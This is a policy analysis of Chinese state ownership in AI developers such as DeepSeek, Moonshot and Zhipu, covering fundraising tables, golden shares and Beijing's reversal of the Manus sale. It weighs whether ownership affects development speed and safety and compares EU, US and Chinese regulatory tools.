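The national AI fund invested only about $150 million in DeepSeek's funding round, though it had at one point planned to lead the round, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. Fortune had reported in May that another state fund, which finances chipmakers, was the lead investor.

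#### The second round

DeepSeek raised another 105.5 billion yuan in October. State investors supplied 27 percent of the money, up from 2 percent in June, according to a report by The Information that 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) summarises. The new investors' money went into a second partnership that holds only 17.265 percent of DeepSeek, so the state's 27 percent share of the funding does not amount to a 27 percent stake in the company.

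An article from the financial newspaper STAR Market Daily, by 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*, lists each investor's share of that partnership. Multiplying by 17.265 percent gives the share of DeepSeek itself:

| State-linked investor | Share of the partnership (%) | Share of DeepSeek (%) |
|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 7.65 | 1.32 |
| CITIC Securities | 7.65 | 1.32 |
| Fund linked to China Life | 4.78 | 0.83 |
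| China Telecom | 2.87 | 0.50 |
| Two vehicles linked to CICC, an investment bank | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Fund linked to SMIC, a chipmaker | 1.60 | 0.28 |
| Total | 26.5 | 4.57 |

The national AI fund invested another 1 billion yuan in the second round. Adding that to the investments in the table brings the state's share of the round to 27 percent, so the registry supports The Information's figure.

The fund's own stake has probably grown to about 0.4 percent. The new shares diluted its 0.28 percent to 0.23, but a billion yuan would buy another 0.16 percent at the 615.5 billion yuan valuation reported in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】DeepSeek據報募資1055億元，最新估值或達6078億元* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's registered capital rose from 16.45 million to 19.92 million yuan. The second partnership accounts for all of that increase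 except shares equal to 0.16 percent of the company, as one would expect if the fund again bought directly.

Together these holdings come to about 5 percent. This rough figure is not comparable with WireScreen's look-through percentages. It treats CITIC Securities and the others as wholly state-owned, although some have private shareholders, and leaves out any state money in the private venture funds that also invested.

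The same filings show that this barely reduced Liang's control. The Standard's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng cements place as world's richest AI model creator* reports that his stake fell from 81.65 to 67.4 percent, the drop that the capital increase would cause if he sold nothing. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) explains that a company 99 percent owned by Liang manages the second partnership, whose investors also have no votes. Liang therefore controls almost 85 percent of all votes, if his own shares carry their normal votes.

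China Mobile's economic interest in DeepSeek is more than three times the national AI fund's, but of the two, only the fund can vote. With 0.4 percent of the vote, the fund cannot outvote Liang on anything. Its vote could still matter if it gives the fund access to information, but reports of the terms mention neither a veto nor special access.

The state investors also accepted the terms they were given. People involved in the deal told 杨 that DeepSeek left almost no room to negotiate and gave investors few documents. One state investor stayed out because its rules barred it from investing through such a structure.

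Look-through ownership calculations can also identify the wrong owners, as may have happened with DeepSeek. WireScreen's August records attribute 1.7 percent of DeepSeek to Pony Ma and 1.0 percent to Xu Chenye, two founders of Tencent, and WireScreen describes this as a personal interest. But Tencent's reported 10 billion yuan investment in the June round would have bought about 2.9 percent, close to the founders' combined 2.7 percent. The two men may be the registered owners of a company that invests on Tencent's behalf.

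### Eighteen government bodies behind Moonshot

Moonshot's Beijing company has 13 direct shareholders, none of them a government body. WireScreen followed them back to more than 30 final owners and found 18 government bodies with 18.1 percent between them:

| Government body | Look-through share (%) |
|---|---|
| National Council for Social Security Fund | 7.4 |
| Shenzhen finance bureau | 2.7 |
| Central government's state assets commission | 1.3 |
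| Yangzhou city government | 1.0 |
| Shanghai's state assets commission | 0.8 |
| Thirteen others | 0.1 to 0.6 each |

The largest holder is the national pension fund, with two-fifths of the total. A pension fund has an obvious financial reason to own part of a fast-growing company, unrelated to directing AI research. Without the fund's holding, the state share would be 10.7 percent, spread over 17 offices in different cities and at different levels of government. Nothing in the ownership records shows that these offices act together.

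The state's total share of Moonshot could also be higher. WireScreen separately recorded 4.5 percent held by state enterprises, 3.6 percent by guidance funds (funds that governments set up to steer money into chosen industries) and 1.8 percent by state-linked insurers. Adding these holdings brings the total to 28 percent, but may count some shares twice, because a guidance fund's money can come from a city already on the list. A newspaper could therefore report that Moonshot is 11, 18 or 28 percent state-owned, depending on what it counts.

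The 18.1 percent figure is WireScreen's calculation and does not appear in any filing. News reports support the general picture of growing state investment. In May, Cheng reported that Moonshot had added China Mobile, the Beijing AI Industry Investment Fund, and a fund under Shanghai's state-owned Guosheng Group as investors. Yicai Global (2026) relayed a similar report.

These reports seem to conflict with WireScreen's remark that a reader of the August register would call Moonshot entirely private. The register may have been out of date, or the new investors may have bought shares in the holding company abroad. Alibaba's stake in Moonshot is also unclear. Reported figures range from about 15 to 36 percent, and neither company has confirmed one.

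Meituan's venture arm, a private investor, led the May round. The state funds invested in a company that private investors already wanted a stake in, as is common in China's recent AI deals.

### Why the state became such a common investor

Ten years ago, much of the money for Chinese technology companies came from abroad. The foreign share has since fallen, as Wang describes in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, an article for ChinaTalk. Foreign investors took part in deals that made up 54.8 percent of Chinese venture capital by value in 2018, but only about 20 percent in 2023. Tension between China and the United States drove many away, and President Biden's 2023 order restricting American investment in Chinese AI drove out more before it took effect.

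Private Chinese funding also shrank. New rules in 2018 cut off the savings products that had supplied much of it. In 2021 Beijing cracked down on its internet companies, fining Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) and removing the ride-hailing company DiDi from app stores. Listing in New York became difficult, so investors had fewer ways to sell their shares at a profit. By 2024 venture funds were raising less than at any time in almost a decade.

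According to Wang, the state supplied 82 percent of new contributions to those funds in 2024. This figure covers money going into venture funds in every industry, so it doesn't mean that the state owns 82 percent of AI start-ups. It also doesn't show whether the state was spending more, because the state's share rises when private contributions fall. For example, suppose the state and private investors each contributed a hypothetical 50 billion yuan one year. If private contributions then fell to 11 billion and the state's stayed the same, the state's share would rise to 82 percent.

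Other figures show that the state did become more active in AI. Government-linked investors took part in fewer than 10 Chinese AI deals a year before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025, according to research by the data company PitchBook that Fortune reported. Their participation grew even though the total value of Chinese AI deals fell from a peak of $23.3 billion in 2021 to between $10 billion and $11 billion a year after 2024.

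#### How guidance funds work

The Chinese state invests in AI developers mainly through guidance funds. By the end of 2024, China's central and local governments had set up more than 2,000 of these funds, with 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) in commitments. That figure includes infrastructure partnerships and money the funds may not have received. Nearly a quarter of the capital the funds invested between 2000 and 2023 went to AI-related companies.

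In January 2025, days after the United States tightened its chip controls, two Chinese ministries created the 60 billion yuan national AI fund that later invested in DeepSeek. A second national fund, of 100 billion yuan, followed within a year to back start-ups in several technologies.

National funds rarely choose start-ups themselves. The 100 billion yuan fund invests in regional funds, which invest in smaller funds usually run by private venture firms. Each level can bring in other investors, including cities and state enterprises. This is how Yangzhou's money could reach Moonshot without the city's name appearing on the register, and why the person who finally picks the company may work for a private firm.

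Investors in this chain can have contractual powers that their ownership percentages don't show. Local governments often require a company to bring business or investment to their area. More than 80 percent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals include a redemption clause, which requires the company to buy back an investor's shares with interest if it misses a target, such as listing on the stock market by a set date. In about two-thirds of cases, the founder is personally liable. An investor with a 3 percent stake and such a clause could put far more pressure on a founder than DeepSeek's non-voting shareholders can.

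### Golden shares in the large platforms

Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are private companies that have grown too large to need money from a city fund. The state has instead taken golden shares in some of their subsidiaries. These are small stakes, often 1 percent, that come with special rights. Xi Jinping encouraged the idea in 2013 to let media companies grow with private money while the state kept some control. In 2017 China's internet regulator told online news providers to adopt it.

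Sayari's *China’s Use of Golden Shares* (2024) traced five cases through company records:

| Group | Subsidiary | State investor and date | Documented rights or changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Beijing Douyin Information Service | Company part-owned by the regulator's fund, April 2021 | A director with a say over strategy, investment, mergers and profits, and a vote on the top three executives and their pay |
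| Kuaishou | Beijing Kuaishou Technology | Beijing's state broadcaster, late 2022 | A new director; Kuaishou denied that the broadcaster had a veto |
| Alibaba | Guangzhou Antler Information Technology | Regulator's fund, January 2023 | A new director and tighter control of content on a video service and a web browser |
| Tencent | Shenzhen Yayue Technology | Company tied to the regulator, October 2023 | None listed |
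| Weibo | Beijing Weimeng Chuangke Network Technology | Regulator's fund, no date given | None listed |

Sayari describes the rights in detail only for ByteDance, where they are considerable for a 1 percent stake. The director, Wu Shugang, had worked for the regulator and monitored online commentary. Sayari links the new directors at Alibaba and Kuaishou to the state because they share names with an official and a former executive of a state media company, which is suggestive but could be a coincidence.

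Chinese records do not label golden shares. Investigators look for signs such as a 1 percent holding, a state owner further up the ownership chain and an unexpected new director, so they could miss some golden shares and mistake other stakes for them. Sayari's list is from February 2024, and the company sells corporate data.

All five cases involve companies that distribute news, video or social media. This fits the purpose Xi described, controlling what people read and watch, better than it fits a plan to direct AI development. Sayari thought the system could spread to other industries. The national AI fund's stake in DeepSeek looks a little like a golden share, since it is tiny and comes with a vote that other outside investors lack. But an ordinary vote on 0.4 percent of the shares is much weaker than the powers of ByteDance's state-appointed director.

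### Developers that the state runs

The state has controlled some developers from the start. China Telecom, a state-owned telecoms group, has an AI unit that trains the TeleChat models. Like any parent company, the group can choose the unit's managers and set its budget. China Telecom also invested about 3 billion yuan in DeepSeek, so, like Tencent, it is both a competitor and a shareholder.

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which develops the InternLM models, are government-backed research institutes. WireScreen groups the Beijing academy's president with the heads of China's other state laboratories. Institutes have no shareholders, so look-through ownership cannot be calculated for them. It is more useful to find out who funds them and who appoints their directors.

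China's AI developers also differ in their personal ties to the Communist Party. WireScreen counted seven party members in a 2025 list of 52 leading figures in Chinese AI. These were officials, laboratory directors and one chief executive, concentrated in organisations the state already runs. Party membership is a crude measure of influence.

In the 2026 comparisons, the Chinese models closest to the American frontier came from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, none of which is state-run.

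"Partly state-owned" could describe any of the first four companies below, and only the last is a state company in the usual sense:

| Company | State's economic interest | What the state can do as an owner |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing Douyin (ByteDance) | 1% | Influence strategy, mergers and senior appointments through a director |
| DeepSeek | About 5% | Vote about 0.4% of the shares against a founder with almost 85% |
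| Zhipu | 4.9%, or 8.4% with Tsinghua | Vote alongside a founder group with 30.2% |
| Moonshot | 18.1% | Try to influence the managers of several funds |
| China Telecom's AI unit | Controlling | Choose the managers and set the budget |

Among the first four developers, the state has the strongest documented powers in the one where its economic interest is smallest. Zhipu's state shareholders might also have more influence than Moonshot's larger group of state shareholders, because Zhipu's founders hold well under half of the shares and would need allies to win a contested vote.

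### Orders that need no shares

In late April 2026, China's top economic planning body told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance not to accept American capital without government clearance, Fortune reported. Meta had bought Manus, a Chinese-founded AI start-up, for $2 billion the year before, and the deal had reportedly alarmed Beijing. The order restricted who could invest in the three companies, which shareholders normally decide. Beijing gave all three the same instruction even though the state's known holdings in them ranged from 1 percent of a ByteDance subsidiary to 18.1 percent of Moonshot's Beijing company.

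Regulators fined Alibaba and had DiDi removed from app stores, and neither action depended on the state owning shares. Beijing could presumably also order an AI developer to delay a model, hand over test results or share its chips without owning a stake in it. Shares may still give the state earlier information or a quieter way to influence a decision. Whether they change how developers behave has to be judged from the developers' conduct.

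The United States also uses legal authority over companies it does not own. Its ban on American investment in some Chinese AI and chip companies took effect in January 2025, so Moonshot's American investors may now need permission from both governments. The US government has also recently begun buying shares in some semiconductor and rare-earth companies.

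## Does state ownership change how fast or how safely a Chinese developer works?

A state shareholder might make a Chinese developer faster or slower, and more careful or less. Arguments about state ownership usually rely on one of five effects, and each predicts something that outsiders could check:

| Possible effect | Why it might happen | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Patient capital | The state can wait longer for a profit | Developers with large state stakes test for longer and release later |
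| More rivals | Cheap public money keeps weak companies in business | More developers survive where state funds invest |
| Local champions | Each city or province wants its own leading company | Duplicate projects, and lenient enforcement for the home company |
| A brake | An owner can tell managers to stop | State-owned developers slow down on request when private ones don't |
| A national race | An owner can put national aims above profit | Developers accept commercial losses for strategic reasons |

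State ownership would make AI development safer if it gave developers patient capital or slowed them down. Extra rivals would mostly make development more dangerous, according to the formal models, and so would local champions if cities shielded them from safety rules. A national race could make it safer or more dangerous, because some of Beijing's aims, such as replacing foreign chips, slow progress.

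The evidence consists of a few cases, two academic studies of the wider AI industry and a patchy record of what developers publish about safety. A study comparing developers that differ only in who owns them would be better, but China has too few frontier developers for that, and most of the known state stakes in them are small or recent.

### What Beijing can do without a stake

If Beijing has already used a power on a company in which it owns nothing, the power can't depend on a stake.

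| Lever | Does it need a stake? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model registration | No | The 2023 rules on generative AI cover public services whoever owns them |
| Content rules | No | They bind companies with and without golden shares |
| Limits on staff travel | No | Two founders of the start-up Manus could not leave China in 2026 |
| Limits on foreign sale or investment | No | Beijing reversed the sale of Manus to Meta |
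| Pressure to use Chinese chips | No, though a stake may add to it | Officials pressed DeepSeek in 2025, before it had outside shareholders |

A regulator can quickly gain power over AI companies without buying shares in them. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the Cyberspace Administration of China had only a marginal role in AI policy in the years after the State Council's 2017 plan. But in 2023 it and six other government bodies issued rules for generative AI. A company whose public chatbot could sway opinion now has to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The rules don't cover models that a company uses only internally, so they give Beijing more control over releases than over training.

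State ownership can still make some difference. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) uses company constitutions, procurement contracts and policy documents to study 15 companies that China's science ministry had named "AI National Champions". In December 2024, the state owned an average of 6.17 percent of each company and had no stake in ten of them.

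Cheng and Lim write that the state owns shares in only three of the companies (iFlytek, Ping An and Hikvision), but their table also shows state shares of 23.72 percent in Yitu and 0.56 percent in Qihoo 360. They call Hikvision majority state-owned but give its state share as 41.6 percent. The average matches the table. They counted shares in the parent company wherever it was listed, so the zeros for Alibaba and Tencent leave out the golden shares in their subsidiaries.

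iFlytek, which makes speech-recognition software, is an example of what a minority stake can do. The state-owned telecoms group China Mobile agreed to buy 15 percent of the company and later held about 12 percent. As part of the deal, iFlytek created a strategic committee with at least one director whom China Mobile nominates. The committee advises the board on long-term plans, large investments and research priorities.

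A director on this committee can argue in private about a research project before it starts, whereas a regulator usually acts on a product that already exists. If state ownership affects safety, this is a likely way for it to do so. But Cheng and Lim don't identify a research decision that changed because of the committee, and China Mobile may be more interested in software for its call centres.

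Beijing also has informal influence over companies it doesn't own. Cheng and Lim cite an earlier study of China's 100 largest private companies, in which only five founders or controlling owners had no formal ties to the party-state. With ties that common, the lack of a state shareholder is weak evidence that a company is independent.

### DeepSeek moves to Huawei chips

DeepSeek allows a rough comparison of a developer before and after state investment. It had long refused outside capital, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b*, so it had no known state stake until the national AI fund invested in June 2026.

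The pressure to use Chinese chips came much earlier. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, officials encouraged it to switch from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's Ascend processors, the Financial Times reported. DeepSeek tried to train its next model, R2, on Ascend chips but could not complete a successful run, even with Huawei engineers on site, and had to delay the model, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reports that Beijing warned Chinese AI companies around the same time to avoid Nvidia's H20 chip.

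DeepSeek has moved closer to Huawei since then:

- **June 2026.** A Huawei-led team claimed to have post-trained DeepSeek's largest model, with 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,000 Ascend chips. Post-training refines a model that has already learned from a large body of text. The claim came from the Shenzhen government, as James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reported.
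- **September.** DeepSeek released versions of several of its software tools for Ascend chips.
- **November.** Unnamed industry sources told a Chinese newspaper that DeepSeek would train its next major model, V5, on Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Until then it had used them mainly for inference, which means running a finished model.
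- **December.** DeepSeek published the code with which it runs V4.1 Flash on Ascend chips, as described in TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues in The Wire China that the national AI fund wants to use its investment to tie DeepSeek's products to the rest of China's AI supply chain. The fund's money came from the third phase of the government's semiconductor fund, which aims to make China less dependent on foreign chips. Many developers around the world use DeepSeek's open models, so if those models run best on Chinese chips, more people will want the chips.

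This plausibly explains the fund's motive, but it explains DeepSeek's behaviour less well, because Zhang's example of DeepSeek moving in this direction, its work with Huawei on the V4 models, came before the fund invested.

DeepSeek also has commercial reasons to work with Huawei. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes a trade in which each company supplies what the other lacks. DeepSeek cannot buy all the computing power it needs, and Huawei has no frontier developer of its own to prove that its chips are good enough. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's technology by 2028 or even 2027, and mention outside pressure as one reason among several.

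DeepSeek would probably have moved towards Huawei even without a state shareholder. If it could freely buy better Nvidia chips but still trained on Huawei's Ascend chips, a commercial explanation would be much harder to defend, although we still could not tell whether the shareholder or the regulator had persuaded it.

The national aim slowed DeepSeek in 2025. The delay had little safety benefit, because engineers trying to get a training run to work are not studying the model's dangers. In Gan's model, waiting helps only because safety research continues in the meantime. Over a longer period, the same policy could make Chinese developers faster, because a good domestic chip would free them from American export controls.

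There is little sign that state money gave DeepSeek its larger ambition either. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reports that founder Liang Wenfeng repeatedly told prospective investors in May 2026 that he remained committed to AGI, so the fund had heard the goal before it had a vote.

### Beijing reverses the sale of Manus

Butterfly Effect, the Chinese start-up behind Manus, had even fewer ties to the state. It had no known state shareholder, took money from the American venture firm Benchmark, and moved its headquarters to Singapore. Manus is an AI agent that carries out tasks such as market research and coding, and its revenue reached an annual rate of $100 million within eight months of launch.

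Meta announced in December 2025 that it was buying Manus for $2 billion, and completed the purchase early in 2026. Chinese regulators had begun reviewing the deal in January. In March the authorities barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China, and in April the country's top economic planning body ordered the companies to undo the sale, as The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* reports.

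Beijing's legal argument was about where the technology came from. According to IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*, regulators treated software built by teams in China as a Chinese asset, even though the company was registered in Singapore. Reports differ on how much of the team was still in China by then. In *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus*, Small (2026) reports that the investigation concerned export controls and technology-transfer law.

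In August Manus said it would operate independently again, according to China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026), so the order had more effect than one person briefed on it had expected. That person had told the Financial Times that the order was mainly a warning, and leverage before a summit with Trump, because a completed deal is so hard to undo.

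Beijing could therefore restrict the movements of a company's founders and overturn a decision by its owners without owning any shares. It used those powers to keep technology in China. Nobody has shown that it has used similar powers to make a developer test a model for longer, though it probably could.

The order may also increase state ownership. Duncan Clark, an early adviser to Alibaba, said founders would now know that "if you start in China, you stay in China". Founders who can't sell to an American company or easily take American money have to raise more money in China, where the state supplies much of the venture capital.

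### Is state capital patient?

In DeepSeek's first funding round, only the national AI fund could sell its stake within the first five years. This is almost the reverse of what the patient-capital argument predicts. The private investors accepted the five-year restriction because of Liang's bargaining power.

DeepSeek didn't become obviously more patient after the fund invested. By July 2026 it was already planning a second round and preparing to list in Shanghai, and it aimed to file that year, people familiar with the matter told Reuters. A company about to list has a strong incentive to show investors an impressive model. A state fund would also be an impatient owner if its deal included a redemption clause, as most Chinese venture deals do.

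Moonshot is a better candidate, because its largest known state investor is the national pension fund, which can wait longer for returns. But Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026 and had the best-scoring Chinese model by late November. It is therefore one of the fastest developers, even though it has the largest measured state share of the five in WireScreen's study. Its record can't rule out that it would have moved even faster with only private shareholders.

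### Does state money keep more companies in the race?

The largest dataset on this comes from Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*. They collected records of 1,863 government venture funds with $912 billion in capital, and traced more than 90 percent of the money to businesses through as many as four layers of other funds. Between 2000 and 2023, the funds invested $184 billion in 9,623 AI firms.

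Private funds cluster in China's rich coastal regions, whereas government funds are spread more evenly. Government funds also chose companies with a weaker record. When the funds invested, the average privately backed firm had produced about three times as much AI software as the average government-backed firm.

The software output of government-backed firms then grew faster than that of privately backed firms, rising by around 500 percent by the end of 2023, though the privately backed firms still produced more in total. A firm that starts small can have a higher growth rate while adding fewer programs. For example, a firm that goes from 10 programs to 60 grows by 500 percent, while one that goes from 30 to 150 grows by only 400 percent but adds more than twice as many programs.

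Government money also attracted private money. Of the firms that received both, about 71 percent got government money first. Private investors were much more likely to follow when a government fund had picked the company directly than when the money had arrived through another fund, especially for firms that had produced little software. Beraja and colleagues think private investors learn from the government's choice, which may indicate that the company is good or that it has political connections.

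All this fits the idea that state capital creates more competitors, but it says much less about frontier AI:

- Beraja and colleagues found AI firms by searching company registrations for terms such as "big data", "robotics" and "automation". That produced 1.4 million firms, very few of which could train a frontier model.
- They counted pieces of software, so a trivial app and an important model could weigh the same.
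- They did not measure safety, or how many firms would have closed without government money.
- Government funds may simply be good at finding companies that were about to grow.

The $184 billion averages about $19 million for each of the 9,623 firms, spread over many years. A government investment of that size could keep a small software company going but would hardly pay for one frontier training run. By comparison, DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion in October 2026 alone, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*.

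State support doesn't keep every company in business, either. Wang cites roughly 80,000 Chinese AI companies that dissolved or deregistered in two years. In Sinica Podcast's *China as a Platform State, with Angela Zhang and Alex Yang*, Angela Zhang and S. Alex Yang of London Business School argue that Beijing builds an arena for private companies and lets them compete, and that this is why competition is so fierce in the industries where China leads.

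Private investors have been keen to fund the leading developers, even on DeepSeek's one-sided terms. So if the state withdrew its money, China would probably have fewer AI companies but nearly as many serious contenders to build its best model.

### Cities that sponsor their own companies

Local governments give AI companies much more than capital. Cheng and Lim find that these governments steer firms mainly through financial support rather than orders. Shenzhen has set aside up to 500 million yuan ($68.6 million) a year for research and for training AI models, and Shandong pays for robotics. Guizhou, a poorer province with a cool climate and plenty of hydropower, attracts data centres with cheap electricity and land.

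Officials have personal reasons to compete. Their superiors judge them partly on economic growth, technological progress and how well they serve national priorities, and AI now counts towards all of these. A mayor who attracts a successful AI company can expect a better career.

Some local governments have also relaxed the rules. In 2022 Wuhan became one of the first Chinese cities to allow fully driverless taxis on public roads, although China had no national law on who was liable for an accident. Baidu had more than 400 of these taxis there by 2024, when one hit a pedestrian. Meituan began commercial drone deliveries in Shenzhen in 2021 and got formal approval from the national aviation regulator in 2023. The online retailer JD.com tested drones across Shaanxi province in 2017, a year before the regulator chose it to lead an official pilot program there.

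Cheng and Lim found no state equity in Baidu or JD.com. Wuhan and Shaanxi wanted the companies' business, which was enough of an incentive without ownership. Companies also try to stay on good terms with officials. One study they cite found that firms spend more on entertainment and donations when a new local leader takes over. It covered 6,541 firm-years (one company in one year) from 2007 to 2018.

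This is the best evidence for any of the five effects, but I have two reservations. First, Cheng and Lim chose cases to illustrate how the system works, not to measure how often it works that way, and a single collision doesn't show that Wuhan was reckless. Second, a driverless taxi that fails hurts people in the city that licensed it, so the city's mayor has some reason to care. If a language model trained in the same city helped someone commit a cyberattack abroad, the hazard externality would apply to the local government as it does to the company, because the city would collect the tax revenue and bear almost none of the damage.

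A city that owns shares in the company has an additional reason to be lenient, because a strict inspection could reduce the value of its investment. The same incentive discourages the city from using its power as an owner to slow the company down.

### Do developers with state shareholders publish more about safety?

If ownership affected safety, we might expect developers with large state stakes to publish different risk frameworks, model reports or test results from the others. The public record up to the end of 2025 allows only a small comparison:

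| Developer | State's position | Published safety practice |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Government-backed institute | A frontier risk framework, written with the consultancy Concordia AI, and a report of tests against it (July 2025) |
| Moonshot | 18.1% in August 2026 | Results of adversarial safety tests in its report on Kimi K2 (2025) |
| Zhipu | 4.9%, or 8.4% with Tsinghua University | Signed the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul (May 2024) |
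| DeepSeek | No known stake before June 2026 | Safety tests alongside its R1 paper in Nature (September 2025) |
| Alibaba | Golden share in a subsidiary | Signed a Chinese industry safety pledge (December 2024) |

DeepSeek and Zhipu signed the Chinese pledge as well. The Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, graded eight developers in its December 2025 *AI Safety Index*. Zhipu and DeepSeek got a D, and Alibaba got a D-minus. Meta and xAI, in which the US federal government had no known stake, also got a D.

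The sample is too small and too confounded to support any inference about the effect of ownership. The only clear difference is that the state-run laboratory produced the most detailed safety framework. But it is also a research institute that doesn't depend on selling a leading chatbot, so it would face less pressure to hurry regardless of who funded it. The ownership stakes and the safety documents also date from different years. And a developer can test a model thoroughly without publishing the results, or publish a good framework and not follow it.

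Comparing the same company over time would be more useful. DeepSeek published safety results for R1 when it had no state shareholder, so its reports on V5 and later models could show whether it discloses more or less now, but new laws or larger models might explain any change.

### An analogy from dangerous industries

Safety is much better documented in coal mining than in AI, because deaths are easier to count than near-misses. In the early 2000s, official figures showed several times as many deaths per tonne of coal in small township and village mines as in China's large state mines. State ownership may not explain the difference, because the state mines were also bigger and better equipped, and many of the small ones operated illegally.

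Political ties seem to make companies less safe. Fisman and Wang's *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (2015) compared Chinese companies in mining and other hazardous industries. Workers died two to three times as often at companies whose senior executives had held high government office. Officials reported fewer major safety violations at those companies in years without a fatal accident, which suggests that connections helped the companies avoid costly precautions. The difference was smaller in provinces where officials needed to meet safety targets to win promotion. Jia and Nie (2017) found higher death rates in coal mining when the central government handed safety regulation to the provinces.

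Mining is only an analogy. Engineers have known for a century how to prevent mine explosions, whereas nobody knows how to make a very capable AI reliably safe. A mining disaster also kills people nearby, and a city can't hide it for long. Still, the pattern matches Cheng and Lim's account of local governments quite well, which is a reason to look at what officials get promoted for before looking at who owns the shares.

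### Washington's shares, contracts and tests

The United States is also considering government stakes in AI companies. The Commerce Department has already taken 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel, and the Pentagon has made at least seven similar deals, according to *Uncle Sam considers buying a seat on the Titanic*. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed taking 50 percent of AI companies for a public fund, and Vice President JD Vance has suggested a vaguer plan for the government to buy some shares, Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports. President Trump has spoken of "partnerships" that would give the government part of the profits of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

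Sanders's plan would give Washington a far larger share of OpenAI than the Chinese state is known to own of DeepSeek, Moonshot or Zhipu. Congress would first have to create a sovereign wealth fund, choose an agency to hold the shares and decide what to do with the proceeds, according to the American Action Forum. The plan's supporters mainly want to share the wealth from AI with the public, though, and half of a company's shares would give the government control only if they carried votes.

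Writing about Washington, Zhang warns that a government with money in an AI company may hesitate to act against it on safety or competition grounds. It might also feel obliged to rescue the company, which would then have less to fear from its own mistakes. The warning applies equally to Chinese city governments that invest in AI companies.

The US government also has influence through contracts. *China's AI Policies*, a draft comparison of the two countries, describes Washington as a provider and arbiter of commercial contracts, especially those that affect national security. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. For OpenAI, that is less than 1 percent of the revenue it expected in 2026, so the threat of losing the contract would not by itself force the company to change its research plans. The contract might matter more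 as an endorsement that other customers notice.

The American and Chinese governments differ most in how they vet models. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US government body now called CAISI test their models before release for dangerous abilities such as hacking. The agreements are voluntary, and CAISI cannot stop an American company from releasing a model that its testers consider dangerous. China requires public chatbots to be registered. The registration process has focused on the content of their answers, and Beijing can keep a chatbot off the market because of its answers about politics.

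## Which regulations would slow which race?

A rule can slow a race by reducing what a competitor gains from hurrying, or by restraining all competitors at once. Many AI rules do neither. They require companies to do more safety work but don't change the reward for arriving first.

| Instrument | Effect on company rivalry | Effect on state rivalry | Effect on safety effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits and safety duties | Little, because speed pays as well as before | Little | Raises it |
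| Limit on pace or compute | Strong among the companies it binds | May shrink the leader's lead | Gives safety research more time |
| Liability | Some, because careless speed costs more | Little, because courts stop at the border | Raises it for harm that a court can trace and a company can pay for |
| Antitrust permission to coordinate | Lets rivals agree to slow down, but doesn't make them do it | None | Helps them share standards |
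| Export controls | Little among American companies | Slow the follower, but add to hostility | None directly |
| Verified agreement between states | Depends on each government binding its own companies | Strong while inspections work | Gives safety research more time |

A domestic limit on pace could be conditional rather than a fixed cap, which is the approach Fist, Khan and colleagues prefer in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. The government would decide in advance how far AI could automate AI research before the risks became severe. If companies passed that point, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into making automation safer or spreading existing AI faster. Fist and his colleagues are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks. The incentives would also have to be large, because a company could refuse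 one worth less to it than its lead.

### What the existing laws change

The European Union has the strongest formal powers. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models and adds duties for the most capable ones. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in this group. Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more, and can order it to withdraw a model from the European market.

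The fine may be too small to outweigh a head start. If a company is worth 20 times its annual revenue, a fine of 3 percent of that revenue is 0.15 percent of the company's value. In Gan's three-lab case, a month's head start raises a lab's expected payoff by 2.75 percent, so arriving two days early would more than cover the fine. Withdrawal from the market is a much bigger threat, because the company would lose the customers it had hurried to win.

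California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027, and Illinois has passed its own law. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about 15 minutes of OpenAI's expected revenue for 2026.

Unlike a voluntary promise, these laws bind all the large developers in a market, so none of them falls behind a local rival by complying. But a company that meets every duty can still train its next model as fast as it likes. The European rules also cover Chinese models sold in Europe, at least formally. If a model has open weights, the Commission can order the developer to stop offering it but cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

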